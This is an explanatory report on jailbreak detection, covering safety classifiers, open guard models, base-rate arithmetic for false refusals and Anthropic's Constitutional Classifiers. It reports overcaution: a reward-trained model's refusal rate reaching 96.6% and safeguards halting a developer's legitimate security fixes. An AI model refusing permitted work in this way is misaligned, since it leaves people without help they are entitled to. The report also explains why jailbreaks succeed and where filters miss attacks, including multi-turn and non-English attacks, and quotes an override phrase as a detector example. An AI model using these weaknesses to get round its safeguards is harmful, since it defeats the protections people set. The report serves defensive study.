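# Jailbreak detection at scale: safety classifiers, guard models and false refusals

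## What a jailbreak filter does, and why rare attacks make false alarms common

Companies that offer AI chat models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as one for a plan to build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets around that training. Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore run automated filters, called safety classifiers, alongside the chat model to score requests or responses and block some of them. Because attacks are a tiny share of the millions of messages users send, a filter that rarely errs on any single message can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

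### Jailbreaks and the limits of safety training

Kumari's *Explained*, a primer for the newspaper Business Standard, describes a jailbreak as an attempt to make a model ignore its developer's safety rules. The damage depends on what those rules were blocking. Anthropic's July 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards notes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor bad behaviour while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs. A narrow jailbreak works on one request or a few. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on most of the target questions in a domain. The difference matters a good deal for weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that yields only one is of limited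 use.

Developers teach a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and helping with the rest. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of how this training fails, named two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because the model has learned to be both helpful and safe, so a prompt that appeals strongly enough to helpfulness can override its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because the model acquires its general abilities from an enormous body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand and answer a harmful request phrased unlike anything in its safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in that smaller set.

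Neither cause has an obvious fix. If a developer weighted safety so heavily that no prompt could override it, the model would refuse many ordinary questions. Extra safety examples help mainly with the kinds of request they cover.

A separate classifier takes in the text (or, in some designs, the main model's internal signals) and returns a score, which ordinary software compares with a cut-off. A refusal by the main model, by contrast, is text generated by the same network that the attacker is trying to steer. The provider can also adjust the classifier without retraining the main model, and Anthropic says an adjustment often takes one to ten days. The drawback for users is that a score above the cut-off ends the exchange, whereas a model can answer the harmless part of a question or ask what the answer is for. Either system can leave a legitimate request unanswered, and researchers call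 this a false refusal, or over-refusal, in both cases.

Providers usually use classifiers together with safety training. Anthropic lists classifiers as one layer beside safety training, access controls and monitoring after the fact. The industry loosely calls all the checks around a model "guardrails."

### Where a check can sit

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, and a good answer is a warning like the one on the bottle.

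A check on the prompt runs before the model has written anything, so it is the earliest chance to stop a request. But if the prompt is a single sentence containing the words "poisonous gas", the check cannot tell whether the answer will be a warning or something harmful. It can also miss attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks often became detectable only once the model had begun to respond.

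A check on the response runs as the model generates text, one batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. Because this check includes the response, the advice to open the windows now counts in the user's favour. The check has to work on unfinished text because a chat service displays answers as they form, and the provider cannot take back what the user has already read. A response can also be ambiguous without its prompt, which may have given an innocent-looking phrase another meaning.

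An exchange classifier reads the response together with the conversation that led to it, which removes that ambiguity but costs more to run. It still has no access to facts outside the conversation, so it can't verify a user's claim to work at a poison-control centre. This limitation is greatest in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge or task serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic writes that legitimate security testing differs from the harmful kind by who is doing the work and under what authorization, and the text of a request establishes neither.

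An activation probe is a very small classifier that scores a conversation from the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes the conversation. In an assessment of Anthropic's own system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that using activations adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced them, and argues that attackers will find them much harder to manipulate than the final output. Only an operator with access to the model's internals can attach a probe, so a business that rents the model through an interface cannot. The probe outputs only a score, so anyone who wants to know why it flagged a conversation has to read the conversation.

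Log review comes last, after the user has the answer, so it cannot block that answer but can take more time. Anthropic points out that monitoring classifiers can outperform live ones because they escape the limits on delay and computing cost. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent variant that adds little computing cost. Anthropic's system appends a short instruction after each response, and the model replies with a compact verdict: whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. On the model Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure agreement between two automated systems, which may both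 overlook the same conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* adds that the check marks conversations for investigation and blocks none. A 1% error rate is tolerable for that purpose, but a blocking filter with the same rate would stop a million harmless requests in every hundred million.

Logs also allow a provider to look across conversations. One question about cleaning products is not suspicious, but a month of increasingly specific follow-ups from the same account might be. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for account-level concerns. This helps to find activity that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. By default, a provider can distinguish its own customers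 but not their end users. Businesses that build products on Claude can choose to pass along an identifier for each end user, and Anthropic advises them that this can help it pinpoint violations more precisely.

### Thresholds and the rates that describe a filter

A classifier's raw output is a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which the classifier fires. Four rates describe what happens next.

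- Recall is the share of harmful requests on which the classifier fires.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests on which it fires.
- Precision is the share of all its flags that are correct.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic on which it fires, rightly or wrongly.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and recall can jump with only a small rise in false positives. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals, setting each threshold so that only a chosen share of a collection of harmless prompts, the false-positive budget, scored above it. With one detector and one family of published jailbreaks, recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. At the higher rate, a service with a hundred million daily requests would block 2.2 million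 more of them each day. With a 1% budget, the best of the internal detectors caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across twelve families.

The result also depended on the choice of harmless prompts. A threshold set to flag at most 5% of curated harmless instructions flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts that real people had typed, depending on the chat model. Tehabsim and colleagues used small open models and attacks that were not adapted to the detector, so their figures are weak evidence of how well a commercial filter performs. They do show that a detector's false-positive rate depends on the traffic it screens, so a rate measured on one collection of prompts may not hold for another.

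Some providers deliberately lower the threshold so that fewer harmful requests get through. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for probably harmless requests that it blocks for this reason.

### One invented day of traffic

In a hypothetical day, a service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table uses false-positive rates reported for two real systems. Anthropic gave 0.38% for its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues gave 0.05% for the successor to those classifiers.

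| Invented day: 100 million requests, 1,000 harmful | False-positive rate 0.38% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 380,000 | about 50,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked per attack caught | about 400 | about 53 |
| Precision | about 0.25% | about 1.9% |

The general formula takes the recall r, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of requests that are harmful:

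precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A flag from the better filter is strong evidence that a request is harmful, because a harmful request is 1,900 times as likely to set it off as a harmless one (0.95 divided by 0.0005). But the odds that a request is harmful are only about 1 to 100,000 before the flag, and multiplying them by 1,900 raises them to only about 1 to 53.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to systems that look for break-ins among a network's ordinary activity, and argued that under reasonable assumptions their limiting factor is the false-alarm rate. False alarms also limit the better filter in the invented day. If it caught every attack, its precision would rise from 1.9% to 2.0%. If it kept its 95% recall and halved its false alarms, its precision would nearly double, to 3.7%.

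The filter's precision depends heavily on the base rate of harmful requests, which outsiders rarely know. With 100,000 harmful requests in the day instead of 1,000, the same filter would reach a precision of about 66%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against impersonation, gives a similar example with 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of genuine users. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the defence's interventions are correct. If one in a thousand is, the same formula gives about 8%. The paper recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, which seems right for jailbreak filters too.

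Because attacks are so rare, a provider's flag rate depends very little on how many of them its filter catches. On the invented day, the 950 correct flags add less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the flag rate, so a filter that caught no attacks would have practically the same rate as one that caught 95% of them. For the same reason, it makes little difference that Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, while Anthropic's summary of the same work calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. A low flag rate published alone is evidence that a filter rarely inconveniences users, but not that it stops attacks.

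One way to reduce false alarms is to check suspicious requests twice. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens every request and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, so a false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Suppose, on the same invented day, that the first stage passes on 5% of harmless requests along with almost all the attacks. The second stage then receives about 5 million requests, and attacks make up about twenty times as large a share of them as of all traffic. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests it receives, it produces about 50,000 false alarms, the same as a single filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. But these are the harmless requests that most resemble attacks, so a 1% error rate is harder to reach on them than on ordinary traffic.

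In real logs, too, most flagged conversations can turn out not to be misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, after a gap in its safeguards, Anthropic had a model search the affected conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming (authorised testing by people who try to break a system) and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

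### Why long sessions make it worse

People use chatbots in sessions, and one false alarm can spoil a whole session. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless requests, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of n harmless requests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 0.1% and 50 requests, the chance is about 5%. A 0.1% false-alarm rate is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for several of their classifiers to fire on 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

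| False-positive rate per request | Sessions of 50 requests interrupted | Sessions of 500 requests interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 17% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 22% |

Real requests are not independent, so false alarms cluster. A session on network security may cross the threshold repeatedly, while one about holiday plans may never come near it. For a given average false-alarm rate, this clustering means that a smaller share of sessions is interrupted, but the interruptions fall on fewer people, who tend to be those whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

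AI agents push the numbers towards the right-hand column. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and it may send hundreds of requests for one instruction from its user. It also reads text that the user never wrote, such as source code, error logs and web pages. If any of that text looks like attack code, it can stay in the conversation, and an exchange classifier then checks it again at each later step. A block in the middle of a task does more harm than an unanswered question because it may leave the work half done. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for easy security improvements to their own product. The agent found an oversight that took one line to fix, the developer went along with it, and the safeguards then stopped the work.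 This is a single, angry account, but the developer had been interrupted this way before.

A provider could instead judge whole sessions, but when attacks are rare, most alerts are still false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied a related problem, detecting agents that an attacker has taken over. One of its detectors scored 0.879 on AUROC, which measures how reliably a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were under attack. When 0.1% were under attack, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

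### What a provider can do when a classifier fires

A flag is only a signal, and a provider can attach very different consequences to it.

- Refuse. The service blocks the request or cuts off the response.
- Steer. The service adds instructions to the model's hidden system prompt so that it responds more carefully. Anthropic gives suspected spam and malware as examples, and says that it stops the response entirely only in a narrow set of cases.
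- Fall back. A less capable model answers instead, on the reasoning that its help is less dangerous.
- Log. The user notices nothing, and the conversation goes into a queue for closer review by a stronger classifier or a person.
- Ask for verification. The user has to show who they are, and sometimes what they need the model for, before the service lifts the restriction.
- Act on the account. Anthropic advises businesses that build on its models to warn, throttle or suspend people who repeatedly violate its terms, and the company itself closes accounts in severe cases.

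A provider can also limit a model without telling the user. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to degrade responses to prompts that seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models, in a way that users would not notice. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Few people would have been affected directly, but no one who received a poor answer could have been sure of the reason. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the protest was so strong that the company switched within days to a visible fallback, which tells users that an older model is responding.

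The severity of a provider's response to a flag should depend on the filter's precision. At 1.9%, closing an account at each flag would shut out some 53 innocent users for every attacker, and having people read every flag, at a minute each, would take about 850 hours a day. Repeated flags are more informative than a single one. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user of the better filter would get three or more in 50 requests about twice in a million sessions, so a run of flags would be fairly strong evidence of an attack. But false alarms cluster. Someone who takes devices apart for a living, or tests networks, will trip the same classifier day after day for the same innocent reason, and will look like a persistent attacker in the logs.

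Something similar may explain a complaint in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, says the company closed their account for cyber abuse after they used it to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied that nobody should be banned simply for reverse-engineering a device, that the blocks were largely accidental, and that a fix was under way.

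## Llama Guard and later open guard models

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can screen text by sending it to a moderation service, which returns scores, or by running a guard model itself. A guard model is a language model adapted to act as a safety classifier and usually released for download. The main difference between the two options is who writes the rules. A moderation service applies its provider's categories, while many guard models read at least part of their policy from the prompt.

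### Fixed categories and the search for rare examples

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. OpenAI replaced the final layer of a small GPT model with eight outputs, each giving the probability that a text belongs to one category. Five categories are broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three cover severe forms (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence). Since each category has its own output, adding a ninth requires labelling new examples and training again.

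Examples of harmful text were hard to find. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017%, or about one in 6,000, involved hateful threats. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random batch of real traffic, and annotators labelled a mixture of random texts, texts that scored above a threshold, and texts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The team retrained the classifier on the results and repeated the process. About 40% of the texts chosen this way fit at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen texts, and hateful threats turned up 22 times as often.

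Classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's own traffic. Public data could also introduce bias. An early version of OpenAI's classifier confidently scored the phrase "black women" as hateful, apparently because the words appeared so often in hateful training examples. The team wrote templates that applied the same insult to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket, and added 69,000 of these sentences to the training data. On hateful content, this raised AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect), from 0.417 to 0.551.

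### A policy written into the prompt

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) criticized the moderation services of the time because each enforced one fixed policy, customers could not retrain them, and none distinguished a user's requests from an assistant's answers. Their alternative, which Meta released in December 2023, was a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to classify conversations.

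Every input to Llama Guard has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of hazard categories with a plain description of what is and is not acceptable under each, the conversation, and a description of the answer format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if "unsafe", adds a line with the numbers of the violated categories. Each word is a single token, so the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first token can serve as a score, on which an operator can set a threshold.

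The team took the opening prompts for its training data from a harmlessness dataset that Anthropic had published. A Llama model wrote responses, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled each prompt and response under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances and self-harm. The team kept a quarter of the resulting 13,997 pairs for testing. To train the model to follow the categories it was given, they also varied the list between training examples. In some examples they deleted categories that the example did not violate. In others they deleted the violated categories and changed the label to "safe", so a question about buying an illegal gun was labelled unsafe when the list included the weapons category and safe when it did not.

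| AUPRC | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective (Google's comment filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat (prompts typed to an open chatbot) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favor Llama Guard because their labels follow the definitions it was trained on, while the other services were built for different definitions. On OpenAI's test set, it scored slightly below OpenAI's own service. It outscored the other services on ToxicChat, but its score there was far below its score on Meta's data.

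At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had 88% precision and 86% recall on Meta's prompts. About 48% of the prompts in Meta's collection were harmful, which implies that the model wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 22% on traffic in which 3.4% of texts are harmful, the share in OpenAI's random sample.

It is less clear how much the categories in the prompt affect the verdict. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and descriptions, and 0.872 when two to four examples per category were added. Replacing Meta's policy with OpenAI's raised the score by only 0.01, so much of the model's judgement probably came from its training. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists the first four generations of Llama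 Guard as not supporting user-defined risk categories.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters. The operator writes the policy, and the model reasons through it in text before giving a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test that put several policies in the prompt at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller 43.6%. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%, the general-purpose models on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 32%, and an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

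OpenAI acknowledges two drawbacks. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning directly from a policy, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. For its own services, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs it in the background while the user gets an answer. Human reviewers can check the written reasoning, but it can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules but use them to generate training data.

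### More categories and a third label

Meta's Llama Guard 4 (2025) has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text and covers fourteen categories, including defamation, election misinformation and abuse of code-running tools. According to Meta's model card, as hosted by NVIDIA, it catches 69% of harmful English responses in Meta's own test set, four points more than Llama Guard 3, and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones, three points fewer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, tested both generations on public datasets and found the newer one worse. On F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100, Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9 across seven sets of English prompts and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.4. Llama Guard 3 also scored higher on English responses. Qwen is a competitor, but it had no obvious reason to favour one Meta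 model over another. More likely, the results differ because Meta's test set follows Meta's policy, while the public datasets follow other policies.

Qwen3Guard addresses this kind of disagreement by adding a third label to "safe" and "unsafe". The new label, "controversial", covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. To find such content, the Qwen team split its 1.19 million training examples into two halves. It trained two classifiers on each half, varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial if the pair disagreed. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

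| F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven English prompt sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The choice of mode changes the score by twelve to fifteen points on these three sets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a headline average of 90.0, but this uses the better mode for each test set, which an operator with unlabelled traffic could not do. With either mode fixed, the average drops to 86 (last row), just below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an earlier guard model. On English responses the two modes score similarly, and Qwen3Guard still leads in both.

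Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version that checks an answer as it is generated, scoring each token once. An ordinary guard model judges a complete text, so it has to reread a growing answer from the start at each check. Checking a 640-token answer every 32 tokens this way means processing 6,720 tokens. Training the streaming version required labels for single tokens, so the team had several language models continue each harmful answer from every point. The team marked the start of the harm at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations turned out unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text so far to be unsafe by itself. The system flags an answer only after two bad tokens in a row, to avoid stopping it over one stray token. On average, the streaming version scored about two F1 points below the ordinary one. In nearly 86% of 813 test responses, the first flagged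 token fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first harmful one.

*PGuard* (2026) uses the internal activity of the chat model it protects, much as an activation probe does, and in the paper's tests it scored responses every ten tokens. The paper compares it with Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, and the choice of mode can raise or lower a rival's score considerably, as the table shows.

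Training a chat model with a classifier that looks only for harm can also make the model refuse too often. The Qwen team rewarded a small chat model whenever Qwen3Guard judged its output safe. On a test of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. After the team added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard, a separate guard model, still rated 98.1% of the responses safe, though a large language model used as a second judge rated only 86.5% safe.

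### Detectors of jailbreak wording

Meta's Prompt Guard looks for the wording of an attack, whereas the models above look for harmful content. It detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model will read, such as a web page, to take control of the model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes two sizes of the current version, Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta trained both on a large collection of known attacks. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and a request that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000.

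A detector that looks for the wording of an attack is unlikely to flag a harmful request made in plain words. A content classifier can miss harm hidden by disguised wording. Because the classifier is a language model, an attack can also manipulate it, which is why Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 directs readers to Prompt Guard 2. Qwen3Guard covers some of both tasks by including "jailbreak" among its categories for prompts.

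Attack wording can be hard to tell from ordinary speech. Meta's page for the first version of Prompt Guard, *Prompt Guard 86M*, includes a sample input that asks the model to recommend a product over all others, and Meta labels it an injection. The sentence would be an injection if it were hidden in a web page, but a shopkeeper setting up a sales assistant might type much the same thing.

Mozilla.ai, which maintains software for running many guard models through one interface, tested Prompt Guard 2 on three public datasets. Its page *Prompt Guard* reports 97% recall on Gandalf, a collection of attacks on a password-guarding chatbot, and a 3.2% false-positive rate on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. On a third set, from the company deepset, F1 was only 0.24 out of 1, so a model can detect known attack styles very well and still perform poorly on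 other data.

*Semalith v1.4* (2026) is a classifier with 184 million parameters, promoted mainly for detecting prompt injections, that also flags many harmless texts. In its developers' own test, it flagged 47.4% of 532 items labelled safe in BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset. IBM's much larger Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 54.9% of the same items, though it did better than Semalith on several sets of plainly harmful requests.

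### What the operator has to decide

An operator's first decision is which hazard categories to keep, since the defaults may not suit the business. Llama Guard 4 counts any response with specialised financial, medical or legal advice as a hazard, so a clinic that kept this category could have its assistant's ordinary medical answers flagged. Meta also advises operators who are especially sensitive to defamation, intellectual property or election claims to use a more complex system, because judging these can require current facts that the model lacks.

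The operator also chooses whether to check prompts, responses or both. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts with Llama Guard 4 prevented more violations than filtering responses but also raised the refusal rate more. The model card for Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, an earlier model that handles images, reports lower recall and more false positives on prompts than on responses, and attributes this to ambiguity.

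An operator needs a score to set a threshold, but some software discards it. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Meta's models, documented on its page *Llama Guard*, returns only a verdict and the violated categories. Even with scores, a threshold does not transfer from one guard model to another. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of automated moderators, measured the gap between each model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The gap averaged 7.6 points for NVIDIA's Aegis, 15.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8 for Google's ShieldGemma. A company has to set the threshold on its own traffic, ideally on a sample that people have labelled.

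Delay and computing requirements depend largely on model size. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The documentation of a third-party testing tool, dtx's *Llama Prompt Guards*, reports that the 22-million-parameter version has about 75% less delay than the larger one, but Meta recommends it mainly for English text on limited hardware. Among larger models, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed, but it generates its reasoning before its verdict, which makes it better suited to the second stage of a cascade than the first.

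A guard model's performance in English is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. Llama Guard 4's recall on Meta's test set is 69% in English but averages 43% across seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Thai. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the Qwen team measured an F1 of 93.9 for WildGuard in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard's largest version scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode, but its Arabic score fell to 43.5 in loose mode. An operator who chooses loose mode to reduce false alarms for English-speaking users may lose much of the protection in other languages.

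### False alarms in outside comparisons

Most published figures for guard models come from the models' makers. *Safety-Flag* ran several guard models on the same labeled items, each through its own interface, and averaged the results over a group of benchmarks.

| | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
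| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B (NVIDIA) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose language models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma has a low false-alarm rate but misses half the harmful items. WildGuard does better than Aegis on both measures, although some guards were trained on data from the benchmarks, which may have improved their results. An ordinary chat model prompted to act as the filter produced by far the most false alarms. Meta's comparison of Llama Guard 4 with Llama Guard 3 implies that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 14% of harmless responses in Meta's English test set, about three times its rate here.

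Guard models have more trouble with long conversations. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard and four other external classifiers, all of which judge each turn separately, on jailbreaks spread over several turns and on harmless conversations about the same topics. The classifiers wrongly flagged between 11.5% and 23.8% of the harmless conversations, and on average each one flagged jailbreaks only after the chat model had already complied. The paper promotes its own detector, which adds up risk across turns and had a false-positive rate of 6.6% to 8.0%, so its results for the other classifiers need independent confirmation. Still, the weakness follows from their design, since a classifier that doesn't use earlier turns cannot detect a jailbreak that builds up gradually.

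*Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests guard models on text, images, audio and video, found that they are still overly sensitive to surface wording, as OpenAI's classifier was in 2022. In one family of general models used as guards, the benchmark's reliability score rose with model size, from 12.2 at 3 billion parameters to 72.4 at 7 billion and 88.6 at 30 billion.

Better training may achieve some of this without the extra size. *Exstill* (2026) compared Polyglot-DC2-Guard, a new guard with four billion parameters, with the Qwen3Guard model of the same size. Their F1 scores were within a point of each other in English and in five other languages. On a separate set of prompts, where a lower flag rate is better, the new model flagged 9.8%, less than half the rate of that Qwen3Guard model. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. These are the developers'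 own measurements, but they suggest that two guards with nearly the same F1 can differ by a factor of two in how often they flag such prompts.

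## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers (2025)

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, describes filters trained on examples generated from written rules. With Llama Guard, the operator instead puts the rules into the prompt every time the model runs. Anthropic's filters are much narrower than a guard model with fourteen hazard categories. They detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the version with the best-known results detects only help with chemical weapons.

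The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks within that field because a novice cannot check a model's answers, and so would need them to be reliably correct and detailed enough to act on for nearly every question that comes up.

A simple calculation in the paper shows why partial answers might help an attacker so little. Suppose a project has 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails. With help from an unrestricted model, each step succeeds 95% of the time, so the whole project succeeds about 8% of the time. With the filter in place, an attacker as good as the best one in Anthropic's tests gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps and a half-detailed answer for the rest, which then succeed 50% of the time. The average chance of success per step is 77%, and the project succeeds about once in 500,000 attempts. By this calculation, the filter reduces the chance of success about 36,000-fold,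 while the paper gives a median of about 100,000-fold. Both figures assume that the steps are independent. Sharma and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration and concede that a real person who notices a failed step can ask again.

### From written rules to training data

The written rules, called a constitution, describe what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The harmful side of the chemical-weapons constitution covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on buying them. The harmless side is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products, school laboratory work and the colours of fireworks, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such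 as phishing and counterfeiting money. The classifier has to treat these as harmless because it is meant to block only chemical-weapons content, and stopping those crimes is left to the chat model's own training.

Several of the harmless entries, such as the purification of natural gas and release systems for computer programs, share wording with harmful ones. They seem to be there to stop the classifier from learning that "purification" or "release" is dangerous in itself, the same kind of mistake that OpenAI's early moderation classifier made with the phrase "black women".

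Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data. A helpful-only model, a version of a chat model trained to help with anything, wrote requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals from the answers. The team then multiplied the examples by translating or paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. For the first prototype, a model also read descriptions of known attacks and invented new ones. The team dropped this step for the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly benign examples it produced were so close to the forbidden categories that their labels became ambiguous. The team also added a fixed pool of harmless queries from outside contractors, which contained no customer conversations.

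The harmless data matters as much as the harmful data because of how the team set its thresholds. It looked for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. One limit was that the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point of refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat. A classifier that scores chemistry homework almost as high as a request for a nerve agent needs a high threshold to stay within such a limit, and will then miss attacks. Better harmless examples lower the homework scores, so the team can lower the threshold. In one experiment, the team trained the classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless constitution, keeping the contractors' pool in both cases. Including the generated examples improved robustness by more than 40%. Leaving out any one of the three groups of harmless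 categories also hurt performance, most clearly for the classifier that checks answers.

Classifiers fine-tuned from a raw pretrained model did better than those fine-tuned from a finished chat model. According to the paper, this is because a chat model has already learned broader notions of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, which conflict with the constitution's narrower rules.

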